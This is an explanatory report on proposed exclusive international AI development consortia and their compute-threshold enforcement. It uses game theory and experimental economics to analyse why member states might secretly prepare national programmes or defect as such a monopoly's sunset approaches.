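# Racing and defection in the last years of an international AI development monopoly

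## What an exclusive international AI project is and how it could end

An exclusive international AI project, or consortium, is a body that several states set up by treaty and that alone may develop the most advanced AI systems, usually called frontier AI. The member states ban all other frontier AI development within their borders. Researchers have published several designs for a consortium, but no state has founded one. In some designs the monopoly is temporary. It lasts for a period called the exclusive phase and ends at the sunset, when the consortium's exclusive right expires under the treaty's own terms. As the sunset approaches, each member has to decide whether to prepare a national AI programme, and if so how openly and how soon, while guessing what the others are deciding.

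### Why anyone proposes a single developer

A company or state that stops for six months to test a powerful AI system lets its rivals gain six months on it, so even developers who fear the technology have a reason to carry on. A monopoly would have no rivals to fall behind. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, makes a detailed case for one. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks, at any level of expertise, more cheaply than people can. MacAskill worries about an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do AI research and progress suddenly speeds up. A sole developer could slow down during it, and he thinks that even pauses of a few months could be very valuable. It could also ban certain dangerous uses, and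 could more easily guard a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

MacAskill's other reason is that if AGI is as powerful as he thinks it may be, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. Another note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. Shared control lowers the chance that one country or one leader ends up in that position. For the same reason, the note favours explicitly temporary arrangements.

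He concedes that a joint project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one, might fall behind competitors, and would involve more governments from which secrets could leak. He also concedes that, compared with regulated private companies, it would concentrate power and might slow innovation. He calls his support for such a project tentative.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, raise a harder objection and argue for halting the work altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody, including an international body, knows how to ensure that a system far smarter than people would pursue human aims. If this is right, a consortium would end the race but still produce a system it could not control.

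### How exclusivity would work

A monopoly provides extra time only while everyone else stays out, so each design needs a rule that inspectors can check. All of the designs base this rule on computing power, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips and a countable number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). A treaty can therefore set a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a training run outside the project is illegal or needs approval.

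Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and MacAskill proposes 10^27, a thousand times more. If 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each did roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, they would reach the lower limit in under three hours and the higher one in about four months. Many models already exceed the lower limit. Scher and colleagues estimate, for example, that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

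Enforcement would begin with cloud providers, which already track the size of training runs for their own business reasons, as Hausenloy and colleagues point out. Governments could order them to block any run above the limit, and signatories could verify one another's enforcement. Later, members would have to track the chips themselves, keep a directory of who owns them, and impose export controls on states that stay outside or break the rules. Scher and colleagues would go further and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips.

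A fixed computation threshold weakens over time because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation every year. Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the threshold over time, and MacAskill would let the project adjust it. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, because capabilities could keep growing under a cap on computation alone. This growth matters both during an exclusive phase and when it ends. If members spend a decade improving algorithms that the threshold stops them from using at full scale, they build up a capability overhang, meaning unused means of progress that allow a sudden jump once the restriction ends.

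Sharing control of the project is difficult because a country that hosts its data centres could seize them. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes. The other founding members would hold 15% between them. These are Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, but major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of all founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders. MacAskill says these measures guard against the United States seizing the data centres once AGI exists. Such a seizure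 would be defection, which means breaking the agreement's rules while still a member, and in this plan the most likely defector worth guarding against is the United States, the strongest member.

### Three designs and how long each would last

MAGIC is the purest monopoly of the three. It would be the only institution allowed to do advanced AI research beyond a set level, probably in one highly secure facility in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would start with systems about as capable as existing models, try to make them provably safe, and only then build more capable ones. If they could not show that a system was safe, they would stop and wait. All signatories would share the benefits, though few would take part in the most sensitive research.

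The paper contains no end date or exit clause. It discusses making the moratorium "sustainable in the long-term" and concludes that "the aim is not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship", but it does not specify who would decide that stewardship had achieved its purpose. Staff would sign non-compete clauses that barred them from similar AI projects after they left. However the project ended, a member that reopened its own programme could not lawfully hire the people who knew most.

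MacAskill's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", takes its name from the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The plan is looser than MAGIC because members could still train models above 10^27 FLOP if the project approved and could verify that the models would not meaningfully automate AI research. Non-member countries that respected the limit would receive a share of the profits and access to the project's AI, while countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

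The draft treaty in the appendix is, in its own words, "an interim arrangement". Definitive arrangements are due "not more than five years after the development of AGI", and by 2045 at the latest. If necessary, an expert committee would rule on whether AGI had arrived. The five-year period may start with the committee's judgement, so members could argue about the deadline. The clause requires new arrangements but does not specify that the monopoly ends, so a member reading it in 2040 could not tell whether 2045 would bring freedom to build, a renewed monopoly or a much stricter regime.

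Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids everyone, including themselves, to train models above 10^24 FLOP, and that approves and monitors runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This is not a joint project, but it belongs in the comparison because its members would face the same question of who is ready to train larger models when the limit ends.

In their main proposal, Scher and colleagues set a condition for ending the halt but no date. The halt would last until superintelligence "can be developed safely", which they expect to take "potentially decades". Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes a more specific test from the same proposal, an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence, and alignment means making AI pursue the aims people intend).

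Existing treaties offer little help with drafting a termination clause. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. These agreements mainly provide for a state that wants to leave early. Finke also separates a relaxation condition, which raises the limit by a step, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. The distinction is useful because a consortium could end in stages, raising the limit each time. The period before each increase would then resemble the monopoly's last year on a smaller scale.

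### Preparation, defection, withdrawal and collapse

Discussions of how such an agreement might fail often run together four things that call for quite different responses.

A member can do a lot to prepare for the sunset without breaking any rule. It can build power stations and data centres, keep its researchers employed on permitted work, and train models just under the threshold. This gives it latency, which means it could build a restricted technology quickly but has not yet done so. A government that deliberately maintains latency as insurance is hedging. How much a member can prepare depends on the threshold, since one that may train at 10^27 FLOP is far closer to the frontier than one that must stop at 10^24.

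Secret defection begins when a member goes beyond what is permitted, for example by hiding a cluster of chips, training above the limit, or copying the consortium's weights. A rush to a forbidden capability, whether secret or open, is called a breakout, and a member's breakout time is how long this would take from its present position. Preparation and the early stages of defection can look identical from outside. For example, a half-empty data centre with a large grid connection could be a sign of either.

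A state that withdraws openly announces that it is leaving, normally after a notice period and often with a stated reason. Other states can still dispute whether it has left or is cheating. North Korea announced that it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

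Collapse is an unplanned end to the project in which the rules and their verification stop at the same time. Members may soon have only guesses about one another, without even the recent inspection reports that an orderly sunset would leave them. A cautious government will then assume that its rivals have more than they actually do.

These can follow from one another. Even if nobody has cheated, heavy lawful preparation by one member makes the others suspect defection, suspicion gives them a reason to withdraw, and the withdrawal of a large enough member can end the inspections for everybody. Cooperation can also end by unraveling, a more purely logical process. If everyone expects cooperation to fail at a known last step, the step before it becomes the last one that matters, and the expectation of failure can spread backwards towards the present.

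### Why the last years differ from the rest

A member has less to lose from expulsion as the sunset approaches. In MacAskill's plan, members receive profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips. A member loses ten years of these benefits if expelled with ten years left, but only one if expelled with one year left. Some penalties could outlast the treaty, above all the loss of reputation. Finke, who assumes that no signatory could switch off another's computers, treats reputation as the main reason to comply. Finke adds that reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, but is uncertain whether they will.

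A head start, measured in months of lead over the others when the restriction ends, becomes more valuable as that date approaches. A secret programme that begins ten years early has to stay hidden all that time, and its chips and methods will be out of date when they become legal to use, while one that begins a year early has to stay hidden only for that year and its results will still be current.

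A lead of a few months matters in the present race because the gaps between competitors are about that size. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A state that started a year before everyone else could therefore erase today's gap or double it. Under MacAskill's terms, the deadline may also fall several years after AGI, when a national programme could restart with AI systems that do the research themselves. A lead of a few months could then grow if each advance speeds up the next, but it will fade if rivals can copy quickly. Nobody yet has evidence from such conditions to show which would happen.

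Members have less reason to prepare early for the sunset if they expect something good to follow it, such as a renewed monopoly or an equal endowment, in which every member receives the same models, know-how or computing power at the end. Finke argues that when an agreement has a fixed expiry date, developers who are confident it will lapse can spend the remaining time preparing, and the renewal vote gives every interested party a date around which to organise its lobbying.

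### Where governments stood in late 2026

No group of states had agreed to a consortium by the end of November 2026, and talks between the two leading AI powers dealt with much smaller steps. At a Washington summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention a joint project. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from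 the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

A consortium faces clear obstacles. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and the US government tightened its restrictions on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen meeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A consortium would require far more of the United States and China than such a treaty would.

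Other efforts are voluntary or still only appeals. In September some American technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation. UN secretary-general António Guterres asked a summit in Barbados on 23 November for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by the following year. The organisers had not planned to adopt a treaty or binding rules there, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

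Company leaders have moved towards slowing AI development, but not towards a single developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legal speed limits on AI development. Amodei had earlier urged coordination with China alongside continued export controls. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also an industry "in which many companies can succeed" (quoted in Mint, *People must remain in control of future*). That preference does not rule out a consortium, since MacAskill's version could hire several companies, but it is hard to reconcile with one project holding the only licence.

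The people who proposed these designs are not pressing hard for them. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper, argued for a ban in a September 2026 article titled *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. MacAskill describes his note as work in progress on a line of research he does not plan to pursue. He published it in case some event suddenly changes political sentiment and leaders want a treaty quickly.

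## Working out when secret preparation begins to pay

Suppose leaders signed a treaty with a fixed end date. Each month until then, every member could follow the rules or secretly start work that the treaty reserved for the consortium. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to estimate when cheating becomes advantageous and what could prevent it.

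### Agreements with and without a last round

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3 points. If both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a consortium of two states, cooperating would mean staying out of frontier development, and defecting would mean running a secret national programme. Whatever the other does, a player scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two self-interested players who meet only once will therefore both defect and score 1 each, though each would have scored 3 if both had cooperated.

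Players who expect to meet again have more to think about. Let w be the weight that a player gives to the next round compared with the present one, so that if w is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now. The weight can stand for impatience or for the chance that there will be a next round, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the choice makes little mathematical difference. Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. A player who keeps cooperating scores 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A player who defects now scores 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

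3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Cooperation can therefore last in an open-ended game if the players value the next round at least half as much as this one. A more forgiving response, such as tit for tat, requires more patience. A player using tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. The opponent can then defect every other round, and cooperation holds only if w is at least two thirds.

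This changes when everyone knows which round is the last. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) set out the argument in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In the final round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players defect. In the round before it, each player knows that the final round will bring defection whatever happens now, so both defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. It implies that two perfectly rational players who agreed to play exactly 100 rounds would not cooperate in any of them.

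In Reinhard Selten's 1978 example, which Trockel (1986) discusses, a chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. Common sense suggests that the chain should start a ruinous price war against the first one to deter the others. But in the twentieth town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain will share the market there. The nineteenth competitor can work this out, so a price war in the nineteenth town would deter nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. Selten called this the chain-store paradox because he thought that deterrence would work in practice, although the formal analysis implied that it would not. A consortium that planned to punish the first cheat to deter others would face the same difficulty, because punishment deters less cheating when fewer months remain.

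An agreement can unravel even if its text contains no end date. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example with slightly different scores: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, −3 for a lone cooperator and x for a lone defector. The game never ends, but the weight on the future falls over time towards one half. If x is 4, players who start out patient enough can cooperate for ever. If x is 5, they cannot cooperate at all, however patient they are at first, because cooperation then requires a weight of at least 0.6 and the weight eventually falls below that. Everyone expects defection from that point on, and backward induction rules out cooperation in earlier rounds too. Members of an open-ended consortium who expected to value it less each year could face the same problem as members of one with a sunset.

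A vague end date may not prevent early defection either if both players know the latest possible date. The philosopher Gregory Kavka observed that if both players know the game cannot go beyond round b, they know they would defect in round b if they reached it, and the induction starts there. MacAskill's final deadline of 2045 could serve as such a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives reasons to doubt that real players could use Kavka's argument. Each would have to calculate exactly when the future stops mattering and be sure that the other had made the same calculation.

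### A calendar for the last months

The prisoner's dilemma has no inspectors or penalties that arrive years later, and it doesn't specify how long a round lasts. The calendar model below adds these features. It is an original illustration, and its numbers are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

A member has x months left until the sunset. If it works in secret for one month, it gains a month of head start, which is worth v. During that month, inspectors catch it with probability q. If they do, the other members expel it, and it loses the benefits of membership, worth b a month, for the x months that remain. It also suffers a penalty K that outlasts the agreement, such as lost trade or a reputation for breaking treaties. The expected cost of a secret month is therefore q(bx + K), and the month pays if

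v > q(bx + K).

As the sunset approaches, x falls and so does the expected cost, while the gain stays the same. Setting the two sides equal gives the date at which secret work begins to pay:

x* = (v/q − K)/b.

Suppose a month of head start is worth as much as a month of membership, so that v and b are both 1. Let the lasting penalty K equal 20 months of membership benefits, and let inspectors have a 2% chance of catching a cheat each month, or about 21% over a year. Then x* = 1/0.02 − 20 = 30. With 31 months to go, the expected loss from a month of secret preparation is 0.02 × 51 = 1.02, slightly more than the gain of 1. With 29 months to go, the expected loss is 0.98, so cheating is worthwhile. A member that cheated for all of the last 30 months would have about a 45% chance of being caught at some point, but cheating would still be worthwhile in each of those months.

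Small improvements in inspection make a large difference. Raising q from 2% to 4% halves v/q from 50 to 25, so with K still at 20, x* falls from 30 months to 5. If q instead stays at 2% and K rises to 50, x* is zero and secret work is never worthwhile.

Tripling b, the benefits of membership, cuts x* from 30 months to 10, but no value of b reduces it to zero. In the last month a member has almost no membership left to lose, so it weighs its gain only against the penalty it will face after leaving the agreement. A consortium that relied on generous profit shares and access to chips could therefore shorten the period of temptation but not remove it.

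### How the starting date moves backwards

So far the members have taken the sunset as fixed. But if all of them are alike, each can work out that the others will also start cheating 30 months before the end. With nine founding members, as in MacAskill's plan, and a 2% monthly chance of catching each one, inspectors would have about an 89% chance of catching at least one within a year. Everyone would then know the treaty was failing. A government that foresees this will expect the agreement to break down about 30 months early.

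A ten-year agreement then effectively ends at month 90, not month 120. A member who repeats the calculation counts back 30 months from the new end and starts to prepare at month 60. If the others expect this too, they will expect the breakdown at month 60 and start at month 30. One more round brings the start to the day the treaty enters into force, so four rounds of reasoning undo ten years of cooperation before anyone has cheated. The number of rounds changes with b, q and K, as the table shows (v is 1 throughout).

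| Monthly chance of detection (q) | Lasting penalty (K) | Monthly value of membership (b) | Months before the end when cheating starts to pay (x*) | Rounds of reasoning that undo ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 1 | 50 | 3 |
| 2% | 20 | 1 | 30 | 4 |
| 2% | 20 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 4% | 20 | 1 | 5 | 24 |
| 2% | 50 | 1 | 0 | does not unravel |

The agreement holds to its last day only if x* is zero or less, which means that

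qK ≥ v.

To deter secret preparation, the chance of detection multiplied by the lasting penalty, K, must at least equal the value of a month's head start. At a 2% monthly chance of detection, K has to be worth 50 months of membership. If K is only 20, inspectors need a 5% monthly chance, or about 46% over a year. The first row of the table matters because K can disappear when an agreement breaks down. If every member has cheated, none of them has much reason or standing to punish the others.

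### What the calendar leaves out

A useful head start cannot be longer than the time a national programme needs to get going. If a state can build everything it needs in 12 months, starting 13 months before the sunset only leaves a finished data centre idle for a month. Judging by Finke's figures, this cap may be low. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest completed frontier facility took around 4 months. With a 12-month cap, secret work in the baseline case would start 12 months before the end instead of 30, and a ten-year agreement would take ten rounds to undo. But these are build times for companies working in the open, and a state that had to hide its purchases and power supply would probably need longer. The cap also applies mainly to buildings and equipment. Research on better algorithms has no obvious finishing point, so a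 member could usefully start it much earlier.

The formula also treats each secret month separately. But a member that intends to keep cheating has slightly more to lose from expulsion, because it would also lose the gains it expects from later secret months. Including these gains changes the starting date in the baseline case from 30 months to about 23 or 24. The condition qK ≥ v stays the same, since there are no later gains to lose in the last month.

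If every member starts preparing on the same day, nobody ends up ahead, but each still has an incentive to prepare because v is then the loss it avoids. A government that stays honest while others cheat is behind when the restriction ends, just as the lone cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma scores 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting too. Fear of falling behind could therefore be enough to make every government start preparing.

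Real members would also differ. The United States would have more votes, more data centres and probably more use for a head start than New Zealand. Each state would have its own x*, and the one with the longest window would cheat first. If inspectors caught it, or if the others expected it to cheat, the effective end would move for everyone. The agreement's security therefore depends on the capable member with the least to lose. But states that cannot see one another's values of v and K cannot calculate one another's starting dates, so they cannot apply the reasoning that moves the end backwards with any precision.

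The most doubtful assumption is that everyone reasons perfectly and knows that everyone else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia article illustrates the problem with a version of the centipede game. Two players take turns removing one or two dollar bills from a stack until somebody takes two or the stack runs out. Backward induction implies that the first player should take two dollars immediately, ending the game with the rest unclaimed. Real players rarely do this. The article adds that the induction requires players to keep believing in each other's strict rationality even after a long run of cooperation that strictly rational players would never have produced. Some philosophers conclude that the usual assumptions undermine themselves. If a player can make the other doubt its rationality by cooperating, and both then do better, it is unclear why a rational player would not cooperate.

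In his 1981 analysis of the chain-store game, Robert Rosenthal proposed a practical alternative in which players assign probabilities to each later choice the others might make, then work backwards from those probabilities to decide what to do. A government in a consortium that sees a 70% chance of its partners staying honest until the final year still expects most of the benefits of membership. It therefore has much less reason to start preparing early than a government that is certain its partners will all cheat at the first profitable moment.

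### Doubt about the other side

Kreps and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of doubt. In their first model, one player thinks there is a small probability, δ, that its opponent can only play tit for tat, and that otherwise the opponent is an ordinary self-interested player. If an ordinary opponent ever defects against a player who has just cooperated, it reveals that it is ordinary, since a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated. Both sides then know they are in the ordinary game and defect until the end. An ordinary opponent therefore has a reason to imitate a tit-for-tat player as long as the cooperation still to come is worth more than the one-off gain from cheating.

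The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and on δ but not on the length of the game. A longer agreement therefore adds years of cooperation, whereas under backward induction nobody cooperates, however long the agreement is. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Leaving aside equilibria that both players could improve on, the paper's formula implies that with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, nobody defects while more than 6/δ + 3 rounds remain. If δ is 10%, the limit is 63 rounds, which would guarantee cooperation for the first 57 months of a ten-year agreement with monthly rounds.

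If δ is only 5%, the limit is 123 rounds and a ten-year agreement has no guarantee. But the formula greatly overstates the danger. In the paper's example, a player is certain that its opponent plays tit for tat. The formula then allows for defection in the last 10 rounds, although a sensible player would defect only in the last one. James Andreoni and John Miller tested the theory in the laboratory and report in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that it predicts behaviour well.

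This could work without trust between governments, as long as each allows some chance that the other will keep its word while its partners do. Cooperation can survive even when nobody believes in that chance. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the first player knows that its opponent is self-interested, but the opponent is not sure that the first player knows. The opponent keeps pretending otherwise, and the first player acts as if deceived because it also gains. The arrangement fails only once the truth becomes common knowledge, which means that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without limit. A public accusation can therefore damage cooperation even if it tells the other members nothing new.

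Cooperation is more fragile if the doubt is about motives. In a second model, each player thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to cheating. Cooperation can then last until near the end, but only if both players have this doubt. If everyone knows that one of them has ordinary selfish payoffs, both defect throughout, even if there is doubt about the other. Even with doubt on both sides, there is another equilibrium in which neither cooperates because neither expects the other to. Two rivals that openly described the consortium as a temporary truce could create those expectations and end up in this equilibrium.

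Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. Learning may have the opposite effect. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Partial cooperation could flourish for a long time before cheats exploited it and wiped it out. A consortium will exist only once, so its members may never get the practice that would teach them to defect earlier.

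### Something left to lose after the end

Defection is certain in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma because that round has only one equilibrium. Many other games have several. Benoit and Krishna's *Finitely Repeated Games* (1985) proves that, under weak conditions, players of such games can achieve almost any reasonable average result if the game is long enough, even when everyone knows which round is last.

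A small addition to the prisoner's dilemma shows why. Suppose that after the last round, the two states must choose whether to trade freely or shut each other out. If both trade, each gains 4 points. If both close their borders, each gains 1, and neither can do better by opening its border alone. Both outcomes are stable, so the states can agree to trade if they both cooperated in the last round and to close their borders if either defected. A defector then gains 2 points in the last round, scoring 5 instead of 3, but loses 3 points afterwards. Cooperating in the last round is therefore better, and the backward induction fails at its first step. If a defector has only an even chance of being caught, its expected loss falls to 1.5 points, which is less than the 2 it gains, so it does better by defecting. This is the condition qK ≥ v again, with K equal to 3 points.

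In their 1998 paper, Benoît and Krishna treat any repeated game as a fixed number of rounds followed by an "end-game", and show that cooperation is possible whenever the end-game contains a large enough threat. The threat has to outweigh only what a player could gain by cheating in the last few rounds, because in earlier rounds the players can punish one another within the game itself. So a treaty designer needs a penalty large enough to deter cheating in the final stretch, not over a full ten years.

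Cooperation also doesn't require every member to have something at stake at the end. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) gives the exact requirement. Roughly, it is enough that some players can gain or lose at the end, if changes in their behaviour can then reward or punish others, and so on until the chain includes everyone. In a consortium, a few members that depended heavily on later trade could give the others a reason to comply, for instance by withholding chip-making equipment from a cheat.

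These penalties matter only if the other members would impose them. Closing a border also hurts the state that closes it, and once the sunset has passed, everyone may prefer to forgive the cheat and resume trade. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) shows that if players can renegotiate in this way, then as the game gets longer, either only one average result survives or every surviving result is efficient, meaning that no player can do better without another doing worse. Punishments that hurt everyone are therefore hard to rely on. A punishment is much more believable if it benefits those who carry it out, for example by dividing the cheat's share of the consortium's assets among them.

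Much of K also comes from relations that outlive the agreement. States that trade, share alliances and sign other treaties with each other are in an open-ended game alongside the consortium, so the earlier rule applies. If they value the next round at least half as much as the present one, a threat to end cooperation can deter defection. Finke's doubts about future trade matter here because advanced AI could weaken these relations just when they are most needed. A state that expects its head start to make it dominant will have a high v, and it will also expect to need other countries less, which lowers K. Suppose that a month of head start is worth three months of membership, with detection still at 2% and K still at 20. Before any cap for lead time, x* is then 130 months, so secret work would be worthwhile from the first day of a ten-year agreement. For it never to be worthwhile, K would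 have to be worth 150 months of membership, which is longer than the whole agreement.

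## What laboratory games show about known and unknown end dates

In the calendar model, an agreement unravels because each government works out when the others will start to cheat. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by paying volunteers to play the prisoner's dilemma against strangers. Most of the volunteers are students and the sums are small, but an experimenter can change how a game ends and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with a treaty.

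### Cooperation first, then a late drop

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (Selten and Stoecker, 1986), 35 first-year students at the University of Bielefeld played 25 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds each. They knew the length of each game and changed opponents after every one. They sat in separate rooms and gave their choices by intercom. In each round, both players earned 60 pfennigs if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 145 and the other lost 50.

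The students learned to cooperate before they learned when to stop cooperating. Selten and Stoecker counted the pairs that cooperated from the first round for at least four rounds, until the game ended or a defection ended cooperation permanently. Three of the 18 pairs did so in the fifth game, and 17 did in the last. Selten and Stoecker also used the students' choices and written reasons to estimate when each student had intended to defect. The average was round 9.2 in the 13th game and round 7.4 in the 25th, so intended defection came about one round earlier every seven games.

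Selten and Stoecker attribute this drift, which resembles backward induction, to simple reactions to the previous game. A student whose opponent had defected first would sometimes plan to defect one round earlier in the next game. A student who had defected first would sometimes wait one round longer, because the opponent might have kept cooperating. Only 21 of 585 responses went against this rule.

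Groups of students drifted toward earlier defection at very different speeds. By the last game, one group was planning to defect at round 5.5 on average and another at round 9. Selten and Stoecker left open whether cooperation would eventually disappear or settle at some level. They also noted that the theory of Kreps and colleagues predicts that even beginners will cooperate until shortly before the end, which real beginners did not do.

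### Whether a known end lowers cooperation from the start

A drop in cooperation in the last rounds would harm a consortium less than weaker cooperation throughout the exclusive phase. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs games of the same expected length, some with a fixed end and some with a random one. Dal Bó made this comparison with 390 students in Los Angeles (*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, 2004). Some played games of exactly four rounds. Others played games that had a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round, decided by a four-sided die, so these also lasted four rounds on average. The table leaves out each player's first three games, when most of the learning took place.

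| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, after four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Random, four rounds expected | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

Players who knew when the game would end cooperated 12 percentage points less in the first round than players who did not, although both groups could expect the same number of rounds. The gap then doubled to 24 points. By the fourth round, players with a known end cooperated about as rarely as people who played only a single round.

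In Dal Bó's experiment, players with a random end cooperated more than players with a known end only after practice. In the first three games, the rates were about 32% with a random end and 31% with a known end. In games seven to ten, they were about 46% and 18%. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, compared a known end, an unknown end and two kinds of random ending, and found no significant effect on cooperation rates. Differences in practice may be one reason the results differ.

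A random ending does not guarantee cooperation. Dal Bó also ran games with two slightly different sets of payoffs and a 50% chance of continuing after each round, which gave the next round a weight of 0.5. By the rule in the previous section, cooperation could last under the first set only if that weight was at least 0.54, and under the second only if it was at least 0.45. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second.

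*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from many experiments with open-ended games and found that, overall, cooperation was more likely where theory allows it to last. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also by Dal Bó and Fréchette, found that cooperation falls to low levels as players gain experience in games where theory does not allow it to last.

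Players seem to anticipate these differences. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players to predict what the other player would do. The predictions were mostly accurate, and players expected cooperation to develop differently in games with a known end than in open-ended ones. If players already expect defection in the last round, it makes sense that they cooperate less in the first.

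### How slowly the breakdown spreads

Selten and Stoecker found that the first defection came earlier as players gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller found that it came later. To find out why the results differed, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five experiments with 340 players in total and ran a new one at New York University, in which each student played 20 or 30 games.

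In laboratory games, beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most adopt a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, then defect for the rest of the game. This removes many of the early defections, so cooperation in the opening rounds can rise. Meanwhile, the chosen round gradually moves earlier. Average cooperation can therefore rise or fall, depending on which change is faster.

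The new experiment had four versions, which combined four or eight rounds with "easy" or "difficult" payoffs. In all of them, each player scored 51 points for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector scored 63 and the cooperator 22 in the easy versions, compared with 87 and 5 in the difficult ones.

Embrey and colleagues describe each version by how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate until somebody defects, for cooperating to earn as much as defecting. In the easy eight-round game, cooperating throughout with a partner of this kind earns 8 × 51 = 408 points. Always defecting against the same partner earns 63 + 7 × 39 = 336, or 72 fewer. Against someone who always defects, a player who starts by cooperating earns 17 points less in the first round than by defecting, and the same afterwards. If p is the probability of meeting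 a cooperative partner, the two strategies earn the same on average when 72p = 17(1 − p), or p = 19%. The table gives this percentage for each version, with the change in cooperation between the first 15 games and the later ones.

| Version | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation | Last-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |
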